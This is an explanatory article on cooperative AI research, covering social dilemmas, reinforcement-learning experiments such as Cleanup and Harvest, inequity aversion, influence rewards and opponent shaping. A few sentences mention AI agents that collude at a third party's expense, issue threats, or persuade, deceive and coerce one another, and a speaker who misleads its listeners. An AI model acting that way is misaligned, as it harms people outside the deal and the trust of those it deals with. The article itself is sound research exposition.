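# Cooperative AI research: from reinforcement learning from scratch to language-model agents

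## Social dilemmas, reinforcement learning and the beginnings of cooperative AI

Cooperative AI research studies how artificial agents whose interests only partly agree can reach outcomes that leave everyone better off, and why they sometimes fail to. The agents may be dealing with each other or with people. An agent is any program that observes a situation and chooses what to do in it. For example, a self-driving car that needs a gap in the next lane depends on another driver, human or machine, who loses a second or two by making room. Two companies that use purchasing programs to negotiate may both want a deal but disagree about the price.

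Much of the theory behind cooperative AI comes from economics and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The methods come from machine learning. From about 2017, most experimenters used reinforcement learning, in which agents start from random behaviour and learn by trial, error and reward, to see whether cooperation would arise. When large language models (the networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text) became able to bargain and follow social rules, most of the attention moved to them. Researchers disagree about what the field gained and lost by this change, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing a few simple games and roughly how each kind of agent works.

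### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, the field's standard example, in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are the ones researchers study most often, according to *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010). The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

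| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more either way, and both players can work this out, so they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate.

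When the game is repeated, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If δ is the probability that another round follows, a player who always cooperates with tit for tat expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Steady cooperation earns at least as much once δ reaches 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation only when δ is below 2/3. When δ is at least 2/3, meaning the game is expected to last three rounds or more, no strategy does better against tit for tat than cooperating throughout.

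The argument works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. People don't always follow this reasoning. Armen Alchian and John Williams, who played a hundred rounds for Flood and Dresher, often cooperated. Even without a known last round, repetition makes cooperation a stable outcome but doesn't guarantee it. The best reply to a player who always defects is to always defect, so constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, and something other than repetition has to lead them to cooperate.

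A pure coordination game poses a different problem. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies a version in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they choose differently. Neither player is tempted to cheat, and the only difficulty is settling on the same one of two equally good equilibria.

In many situations, called mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together. One gets 2 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky, the other gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they go separately. The prisoner's dilemma is also a mixed-motive game. Such games are the usual case. Sorting all games with two players and two actions by how each player ranks the outcomes gives 144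 kinds, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

### Conventions and norms

Driving on the right is a convention, one of several workable patterns of behaviour, which people keep up because others already follow it. Driving on the left would work as well, but a driver who knows that everyone else keeps right will do the same without police enforcement. Staying off the hard shoulder in a traffic jam is a norm, a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds by approval and disapproval. Drivers can get home sooner by using the shoulder, so if they stay off it, they do so partly because other people honk, glare or note the number plate. Honking is a sanction, an act that rewards or punishes someone for following or breaking a norm.

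A convention selects one equilibrium of a game, whereas sanctions change the game's payoffs. A sanction that deducts 3 points for every defection in the table above lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 and the payoff for mutual defection to −2. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. But punishment is itself a social dilemma, because punishing people usually makes the punisher worse off and everyone would rather leave it to somebody else.

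Dafoe and colleagues make much the same distinction. Shoham and Tennenholtz used "convention" more broadly, for any rule that leaves each agent only one permitted action. Under their definition, universal cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is also a convention. A claim that agents "developed a convention" therefore means little unless the reader knows which game they were playing.

### How the agents work

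Reinforcement learning rests on the idea that the tendency to produce an action should grow stronger if the results are favourable, as Sandholm and Crites (1996) put it in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, observes the new state and adjusts. It repeats this loop, often millions of times. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training from scratch, or tabula rasa (Latin for "blank slate"), means that the policy starts out random, and that the learner gets no human data and is not told what the moves mean or which of them counts as cooperating.

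One of the simplest methods, Q-learning, keeps a table of scores. Vassiliades and Christodoulou applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma by letting the state be what both players did in the previous round. That gives four states with two actions each, so eight scores. Each score estimates the total reward that will follow from an action in a state, with later rewards counting for less. After every round the program moves the score it has just used towards a target, namely the reward it received plus the discounted score of the best action in the new state:

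new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best next score − old score)

α sets how far each update moves the score, and γ sets how much future rewards count; both were 0.9. If all scores start at zero, one successful defection, which earns 5, raises the score for defecting to 4.5, while one round of mutual cooperation, which earns 3, raises the score for cooperating to only 2.7. The program picks high-scoring actions more often but keeps trying the others.

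With several learners, the same loop runs inside a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of players, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each player. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) uses this definition to identify the main difficulty. As long as the other players follow fixed policies, even partly random ones, a learner can treat them as part of its environment, and single-agent methods work. Once the others learn too, the environment changes whenever their policies do, and the mathematical guarantees for a single learner no longer hold. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this process as a chain of joint policies, in which each agent's update moves the whole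 group to a new combination of policies and the next update starts from there.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the damage clearly. Two learners with no prior knowledge begin by choosing roughly at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time regardless, defecting scores 3 points a round on average and cooperating scores 1.5, so both learners drift towards defection. By the time each cooperates in only one round out of ten, defecting scores 1.4, and the scores from the early rounds no longer reflect how the partner plays. A learner that switched to cooperation on its own would then average only 0.3. Cooperating is the better choice only if the partner's cooperation depends on one's own, and random early play gives neither learner much chance to discover that.

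Unlike an agent that learns from scratch, a language-model agent starts with a model that has already been trained. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Its training text very probably included the prisoner's dilemma, advice on how to play it and many human opinions about betrayal. The model only produces text, so a programmer turns it into an agent by putting it inside a loop. A program sends the model a prompt containing the situation, the rules, the goal and a record of earlier events. The model returns some text, perhaps a few lines of reasoning and then the word "cooperate". The program extracts the choice, carries it out, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, provides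 this machinery for groups of agents. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually don't change during this process. If the agent adapts to its partner, it does so by in-context learning, from the information in the prompt.

### From computer tournaments to a research field

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. Tit for tat won, and won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew the first result. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it answers a defection at once, it forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again, and other players can easily recognize its strategy. Its success depended on which other programs entered. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) note in *New Winning Strategies for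 the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that researchers regularly propose strategies that outperform it. People wrote tit for tat, so its success did not show whether a program could learn to cooperate on its own.

Sandholm and Crites took up that question in 1996 with a variety of Q-learners. All of them learned to play optimally against tit for tat, a fixed opponent, but they struggled against another learner, both for the reason given above and because nothing in their design favoured cooperation. Learners did best with a longer record of past rounds, a table of scores instead of a neural network, and a longer period of exploration. Even so, Vassiliades and Christodoulou report that mutual cooperation reached only 50 per cent of the final rounds, after 62.5 million rounds of play.

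Vassiliades and Christodoulou later got worse results in a much shorter run. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability of mutual cooperation was about 0.12 after 1,000 rounds. Their learners' discount factor, which plays the same part as δ, was 0.9, well above the 2/3 at which cooperating with tit for tat becomes worthwhile, so a stable cooperative outcome existed, but the learners did not find it. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better payoffs that kept the game a prisoner's dilemma. It arrived at 6.37 for a lone defector, 3.01 for mutual cooperation, −41.04 for mutual defection and −44.05 for a lone cooperator, and with these payoffs the probability of mutual cooperation rose to almost 1. Defecting still gave a higher payoff in any single round, but a spell of mutual defection now did far more harm, which made a large difference for learners of this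 kind.

Shoham and Tennenholtz asked in 1997 how a whole population could settle on a convention without central direction. In their example, factory robots must all come to use the same one of two attachment parts, neither of which existed when the robots were designed. The learning rule therefore could not refer to particular actions or agents. Pairs of agents met at random, and each agent switched to the other action whenever that action had brought it more total reward over the period it remembered. They proved that under this rule a convention arises with probability arbitrarily close to 1, given enough meetings, and that the population never leaves it. For n agents, the number of meetings needed grows at least in proportion to n log n. In simulations of the coordination game with 100 agents and 800 meetings, about 16 per agent, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed in 3,010 of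 4,000 runs. When agents wiped their memory each time they changed action, this rose to 3,298 runs.

The proof also covers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 2 points when both defect, so repeated mutual defection pushes agents to try something else. But the same simple learners that had quickly agreed on a shared action took so long to give up a private advantage and cooperate that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged the rule useless for most practical purposes.

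Over the next two decades, neural networks replaced tables of scores in reinforcement learning. The combination, called deep reinforcement learning, beat human champions at Go. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) applied it to social dilemmas that unfold over many time steps, where cooperating is a learned policy rather than a single move.

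In December 2020 Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, set out an agenda for the field. They argued that machine learning had put too much effort into games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which players have no reason to cooperate. By their rough count, such games received 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. They called for a shift towards social dilemmas and for work on four capabilities. Agents need to understand what others believe, want and are likely to do, communicate even with parties who have reason to mislead them, and make commitments that others can believe. Groups also need institutions, from informal norms to formal rules, that make cooperation easier.

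The agenda also distinguished the field from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine's aims match those of the person it serves. Dafoe and colleagues called alignment a "vertical" problem and placed cooperative AI among the "horizontal" ones, which involve several parties whose wishes all count. They conceded that cooperative skills can also cause harm, since an agent that can commit itself to a promise can also commit itself to a threat, and two agents that cooperate well can do so at the expense of a third.

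Funding followed within months, when a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021 announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. The charity began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum page *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that works on game theory for advanced AI agents, according to its *Announcements* page. The foundation's seminar list gives some idea of where attention went afterwards. Talks in 2022 covered topics such as cultural evolution and how to train the social abilities behind cooperation. A talk in September 2025 was about whether language-model agents cooperate, and one in November 2026 covered how well AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other. Reinforcement learning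 in mixed-motive games was still on the programme in May 2026.

Researchers now hold three positions on how to proceed. Some train agents from scratch, arguing that we can learn how cooperation arises only by watching agents discover it from reward, without human examples to copy. Others start from language models, arguing that human cooperation depends on language, shared knowledge and existing norms, which a language model has already absorbed in some form and an agent trained from scratch is unlikely to reinvent. A third group applies reinforcement learning to language models, aiming to keep that social knowledge and use reward to make the agents act on it when something is at stake.

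## The case for training from scratch: cooperation learned from reward

Researchers who train agents from scratch want to trace cooperation to its causes. If an agent that began with random moves learns to share, the cause must lie in its rewards, its surroundings, its learning rule or the other agents. An experimenter can change any of these and rerun the experiment. Leibo and colleagues (2017) called their approach descriptive because they asked what social effects follow when every agent uses a given learning rule, not which rule an agent ought to use. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports that these researchers often say they are looking for "the minimal set of maximally general priors", where a prior is anything the designer builds in before learning starts.

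A second argument is that agents learning together create hard problems for one another. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine someone playing Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and whoever finds it has nothing left to learn. Once a second player adds white stones, the game is hard enough to have occupied people for millennia. A lone learner gets only as clever as its environment requires, so researchers have to keep building new environments by hand, a bottleneck known as the "problem problem". With several learners, when one changes its strategy, the others' old behaviour stops working and they have to find something new. The resulting sequence of challenges, which nobody designed, is called an autocurriculum.

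Cooperation might produce such a sequence too. Suppose villagers stop overfishing by punishing whoever takes too much. Punishing is itself a social dilemma, and if the village hires watchmen to do it, somebody has to check that the watchmen do their job. On this view, each solved dilemma creates another, and the group needs ever more elaborate institutions.

Much of the evidence that learners can push each other to develop new skills comes from games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, chess and Go. The 2019 paper concedes that progress isn't guaranteed even in these games. Players of rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same three strategies forever, and programs that train against themselves can lose the ability to beat their earlier versions, so successful programs usually keep a varied set of old opponents to train against.

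### Sequential social dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing a move. Someone who fishes a lake has no such move. They have to learn how to catch fish at all, and how many to leave, while other people are learning the same things. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to cover such cases. Their definition uses four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if

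- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma gives players two reasons to defect. One is greed, because a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. The other is fear, because cooperating alone is worse than mutual defection. Chicken has only greed, since a player does worst when both defect. The stag hunt has only fear, since nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates.

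In a sequential social dilemma, the same inequalities apply to the average returns of learned policies. R, for example, is a player's expected total reward from a given starting state, with later rewards discounted, when both players follow cooperative policies. A game qualifies if the four returns satisfy the inequalities for at least one starting state.

To decide which policies count as cooperative, the researchers choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and the rest are neither. Leibo and colleagues obtained the two groups by training some agents in conditions that made them peaceful and others in conditions that made them aggressive. They then drew agents from each group, let them play an episode, entered the rewards in a two-by-two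 table, and repeated this until the averages settled. So whether a game counts as a social dilemma depends partly on which policies the training produced and which behaviour the researchers chose to measure.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried this on two games played on a grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. Players can also attack each other with a beam, which counts as defection. A player who is hit twice is out of the game for a set time. The attacker earns no points for this but can collect apples undisturbed in the meantime.

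In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is higher if both are within that radius. Hunting alone counts as defection.

Each player learned by Q-learning, using a small neural network (two hidden layers of 32 units) instead of a table of scores. The player saw the part of the grid around it as coloured pixels and treated the other player as part of the environment. It chose all its actions at random at first, but only one in ten by the end of training.

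After 40 million training steps in Gathering, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed a rival for longer. When the measured returns formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of an aggressive rival gave players a reason to be aggressive themselves, because two aggressive players take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a larger radius led to more joint hunting. The wolves learned either to meet first and hunt together, or to have one find the prey and wait for the other.

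Changes to the agents themselves had less obvious effects.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | more defection | more defection |
| More stored experience to learn from | less defection | less defection |
| Larger neural network | more defection | less defection |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is the better choice only for a player who gives enough weight to future rewards. In Gathering, patience instead made agents more aggressive, probably because the benefit of attacking a rival comes later, when the attacker collects apples the rival can't take. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, even patient agents didn't fight.

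The effect of network size is the best argument for training from scratch. In Gathering, defecting means aiming at a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples, so a larger network made defection easier to learn. In Wolfpack, the difficult skill is hunting together, and a larger network helped cooperation. Both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma in a payoff table, so a researcher with only the table would predict the same behaviour in both.

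These results support the claim that training from scratch lets researchers trace the causes of agents' behaviour. Nobody told the agents to fight or share, and their behaviour changed with scarcity and the group bonus. But the agents cooperated only when doing so rewarded each of them fairly directly.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied two harder five-player games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In an intertemporal social dilemma, defecting is the best choice in the short term but harms the group later.

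In Cleanup, players collect apples from a field. Waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows the apples' growth, and once it covers 40 per cent of the water's surface, no apples grow. Each episode begins just past that point, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water before anyone can collect apples. Cleaning brings no reward, and whoever is in the field can take the apples that grow as a result. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals have to give something up to provide a resource that everyone shares.

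Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals are tempted to take too much of a shared resource. An apple's chance of growing back at each step depends on how many other apples lie within two squares. The chance is 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. Players who strip a patch therefore destroy it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Julien Perolat and others introduced an earlier version, called Commons, in 2017. In both games a player can also fine another, which deducts 1 point from the player and 50 from the target.

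A two-by-two table can't show the payoffs for five players, so Hughes and colleagues plotted what a player would earn by cooperating or by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. They created reliable cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward. The curves confirmed that both games are social dilemmas.

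Agents rewarded only for the apples they picked themselves did badly. Hughes and colleagues trained such agents with A3C, a standard method in which one network learns to choose actions and to estimate how much reward will follow, and the agents reached no good outcome in either game. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method and recorded a total group reward of 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets when everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

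Newer learning methods haven't removed the problem. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained selfish agents with PPO, a widely used successor to A3C. They used the versions of both games in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. In Harvest, groups of two to four players kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven depleted them. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else, so its share of the loss shrinks as the group grows.

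### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents wanted. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they have less than others and when they have more. Hughes and colleagues turned this preference, called inequity aversion, into a reward for learning agents. In a game with N players, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

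Here rᵢ is the reward from the game at that step, and the sums run over all the other players j. The first penalty applies when others are ahead and works roughly like envy. The second applies when the agent itself is ahead and works roughly like guilt. The weights α and β set their strength. Players rarely eat apples at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals, e, in which older rewards fade:

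new e = γλ × old e + r

In this update γ is the usual discount factor and λ sets how much faster old rewards fade.

In a search over possible weights, α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt gave the best results. Suppose γλ is 0.9 and agent A, whose running total was 10, eats an apple worth 1. Its new total is 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The other four players have totals of 12, 6, 2 and 2. A is ahead of three of them, by 4, 8 and 8, so the guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 20 = 0.25. It is 2 behind the other, so the envy penalty is 5/4 × 2 = 2.5. A's reward for the apple therefore falls from 1 to 0.75 if only guilt is applied, or to −1.5 if only envy is applied.

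Suppose nobody eats an apple in the next step. If an envious A does nothing, its total falls to 9 and the leader's to 10.8, and A receives −5/4 × 1.8 = −2.25. If A fines the leader, A loses 1 point, but the leader's total drops far below A's and the envy penalty disappears, so A receives −1. Fining therefore gives A a higher immediate reward, although it brings A no apples.

This helps explain why the two motives worked in different games. Guilt helped in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly removed large amounts of waste. Envy did not help in Cleanup because fines can discourage apple-picking but don't make cleaning more attractive.

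In Harvest, players cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. Guilt helped only a little, because whether holding back reduces the guilt penalty depends on the arrangement of apples, which keeps changing. Envy worked much better, even when only one of the five agents had it. Players who pick too much tend to be ahead, so an envious agent fines them while they are overpicking.

The timing of the extra reward mattered as much as fairness. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the reward, its benefit disappeared. Learners find it hard to connect taking an apple now with an empty field hundreds of steps later, and the penalties gave them earlier feedback.

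Both solutions had serious weaknesses. The envious agents lost a great deal of reward to fines. Selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones, so guilt worked only if most of the group had it. The weights don't transfer well either. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used the same weights in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and got no cooperation. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. In a single round, a guilt weight of 0.05 lowers the lone defector's payoff only from 0 to −0.15, which is still well above the −1 for mutual cooperation. The weight would have to exceed 1/3 to make defecting against a cooperator worse than cooperating. A small weight can have more effect in Cleanup, because an agent's lead builds up in the running totals.

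### Rewarding influence

Inequity-averse agents need to see what everyone else has earned. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding an agent for affecting what others do. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of its reward from the game and an influence reward. For agent k, the influence reward is

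cₖ = Σ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the other agents j. The first probability distribution describes what j will do in its situation sⱼ given k's actual action aₖ. The second averages over the actions k could have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. Suppose k moves half the time, and j goes north with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays still. On average j goes north half the time, and k earns a reward of about 0.37 for moving. If j ignored k, the reward would be zero.

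In one Cleanup run, an agent with this reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Other agents could then tell from its movement that there was an apple outside their own view. Jaques and colleagues also tried the reward on a separate message channel. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others so that it could estimate its influence without access to their policies. The influence reward raised the group's total reward in all three experiments. The totals exceeded the previous best results, from Hughes and colleagues, of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest.

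However, the formula does not favour cooperation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that an agent earns the reward whether or not its influence benefits anybody. Blocking a narrow passage, for example, also changes what others do. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged the risk but argued that messages are safer, because a listener rewarded only for collecting apples will learn to ignore useless messages. Agents that responded more to messages did earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled its listeners would lose influence over them, which might not happen between strangers.

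### How much social motive the agents needed

Willis and colleagues measured how unselfish agents had to be to cooperate. Each agent kept a share s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The researchers first trained seven agents selfishly, then lowered s in stages until the group did about as well as it ever would. In Harvest this happened at s = 0.29, where an agent's own apple is worth about two and a half times as much to it as another player's. Average group reward there rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. Cleanup required s = 0.25, where an agent's own apple is worth twice as much to it as another player's. When training started from agents that had only ever played alone, slightly more selfish groups also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. So part of the difficulty was unlearning habits from selfish play.

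A third game in their experiment shows why it is hard to infer causes from behaviour. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it, and a green one gives 2 points shared among all five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish player does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents trained directly in the five-player game ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. They found the better policy only when training began with one player and added the others gradually. An observer could easily have blamed the first result on the incentives, which appear to reward selfishness, when the agents had failed to learn the better policy.

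These games give little support to the autocurriculum argument. In 2019 Leibo and colleagues pointed to the agents that fined over-harvesters as a hint of an emerging institution. Those agents did learn to police the others, but they had a built-in envy term that made policing rewarding. The experiment also didn't reach the next problem in the predicted sequence, a dispute over who should bear the burden of policing. When selfish agents overharvested, they emptied the field and had no further problem to solve.

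### How blank was the slate?

The policies in Cleanup and Harvest mostly started from random behaviour, and no one showed the agents examples of cooperation. But the successful agents were given more than a reward for collecting apples. Hughes and colleagues based the extra reward on research on people, tuned its strength by search, and let every agent see the others' running reward totals. They also built a powerful means of punishment into the game. Du and colleagues reviewed ways of resolving sequential social dilemmas and sorted them by the mechanism the designers used: concern for others' rewards, attention to one's effect on others, reputation and norms, or binding contracts. Opponent shaping, which belongs to the second group, can change how an agent learns while leaving its reward selfish.

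Defenders of training from scratch can accept all this. People also bring motives to social dilemmas, and Hughes and colleagues wanted to find out which individual tendencies lead a group to cooperate. They did not train every agent on the group's total reward, because that would have assumed the altruism they wanted to explain. An inequity-averse agent is not told to clean water or to spare the last apple in a patch. It has to learn to do these things, and the researchers did not build in the result that guilt helps in one game and envy in the other.

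Wang and colleagues let agents' motives evolve instead of having a designer specify them. They kept a population of 50 agents, drew five at a time to play, and gave each player a small extra network that turned all five players' recent rewards into an additional reward of its own. Learning changed the agents' behaviour within their lifetimes, while selection and random mutation changed the extra networks more slowly.

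When each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured agents that earned more for themselves, the extra networks made no difference in Cleanup and only a moderate one in Harvest. Evolutionary theory predicts this when individuals meet at random, because a selfish agent does better than the altruists it plays with. Two changes to selection solved the problem. In one, the researchers matched cooperative agents with each other, for instance by counting how often each had cleaned. In the other, agents still met at random, but all five players in a game shared one reward network, and selection favoured networks that produced a high group total. This second version did about as well as the hand-designed inequity aversion. In Cleanup, agents evolved a simple motive, which was to find it rewarding when others received rewards. In Harvest, they evolved a more complicated one, with two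 large weights of opposite sign.

This reply removes the need for a person to choose the weights, but the researchers still decided that reward networks should compete on the group's total and that all the players in a game should share one network. They also gave the agents perfect knowledge of each other's rewards. The agents had to learn how to cooperate, but the experiment's design created the pressure to care about the group. Even so, comparing the versions shows that, with the same games and the same learning method, cooperation depended on whom the agents met and on whether selection favoured the individual or the group. This is hard to learn from agents already trained on many human examples.

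## Training agents to anticipate how others learn

In Cleanup and Harvest, selfish agents began to cooperate after researchers changed their rewards. Opponent shaping keeps the reward selfish but has an agent consider how its behaviour affects what its partner learns, and so how the partner will treat it later. A selfish agent that does this may do best by cooperating. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including a possible ally. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, the first such method for reinforcement learners.

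### Why independent learners defect

Foerster and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Altmann and colleagues' game. Each player scores −2 if both defect. Cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so each scores −1 if both cooperate.

A naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. It works out which small change to its own policy would raise its own return and takes a step in that direction:

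change in θᴬ = δ ∇ᴬVᴬ

Here θᴬ stands for the numbers that define agent A's policy, and δ is the step size. Vᴬ is A's expected return, which depends on both agents' policies. The gradient ∇ᴬ is how fast the return rises as each number in θᴬ increases.

A simplified case shows where two such learners end up. Suppose B cooperates with probability q whatever A does. A cooperates with probability p if B cooperated in the previous round and with probability s if B defected. A therefore cooperates in a share s + (p − s)q of all rounds, and if every round counts equally, the average rewards are

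Vᴬ = −2 − [s + (p − s)q] + 2q

Vᴮ = −2 − q + 2[s + (p − s)q]

Raising p changes A's reward at a rate of −q, and raising s changes it at a rate of −(1 − q). Both rates are negative, so A learns to cooperate less often after either move. Raising q changes B's reward at a rate of 2(p − s) − 1, so B learns to cooperate only if p exceeds s by more than 1/2, meaning that A clearly rewards cooperation. With random starting policies, p and s are usually close together, and A's learning soon drives both towards zero. A would gain from reciprocating only after B changed its policy in response, and A's update doesn't account for that change.

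### Deriving the extra term

LOLA puts it back in. If B is a naive learner with step size η, its next step will be

Δθᴮ = η ∇ᴮVᴮ

Instead of its return against B's present policy, A maximises its return after that step, Vᴬ(θᴬ, θᴮ + Δθᴮ). For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

Vᴬ(θᴬ, θᴮ + Δθᴮ) ≈ Vᴬ(θᴬ, θᴮ) + (Δθᴮ)ᵀ ∇ᴮVᴬ

The added product is the size of B's step multiplied by how much that step helps A. A now needs to know how this sum changes with θᴬ. B's step depends on θᴬ, because what B learns depends on how A plays. Substituting B's step and differentiating gives the LOLA update:

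change in θᴬ = δ ∇ᴬVᴬ + δη (∇ᴮVᴬ)ᵀ ∇ᴬ∇ᴮVᴮ

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇ᴮVᴬ measures how much A would gain from a change in B's policy, and ∇ᴬ∇ᴮVᴮ measures how A's policy alters the direction in which B learns. (∇ᴮVᴬ also depends on θᴬ, which would give a third term. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to concentrate on A's influence over B's learning.)

In the simplified case, suppose p, s and q all start at 1/2. More cooperation by B is worth 2 − (p − s) = 2 to A. Raising p increases B's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 2, and raising s reduces it at the same rate. With η = 0.25, the extra term is therefore +1 for p and −1 for s. The naive rates were both −0.5, so A now raises p at a rate of 0.5 and lowers s at a rate of 1.5. A learns to return cooperation and stop rewarding defection. Once the gap between p and s exceeds 1/2, B's selfish learning leads it to cooperate.

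If η were below 1/8, the extra term would be too weak to raise p. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in the full repeated prisoner's dilemma, where several methods all ended in mutual defection when the anticipated step was small.

### Tit for tat from two selfish learners

In the main experiment, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Both agents started with random policies and could calculate their gradients exactly. At the end of 50 training runs, LOLA agents played tit for tat with a probability of 81.0 per cent and earned −1.06 a round, close to the −1 each would earn if both always cooperated. Naive learners played it with a probability of 20.8 per cent and earned −1.98. Nobody had programmed tit for tat into the agents, and its appearance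 surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

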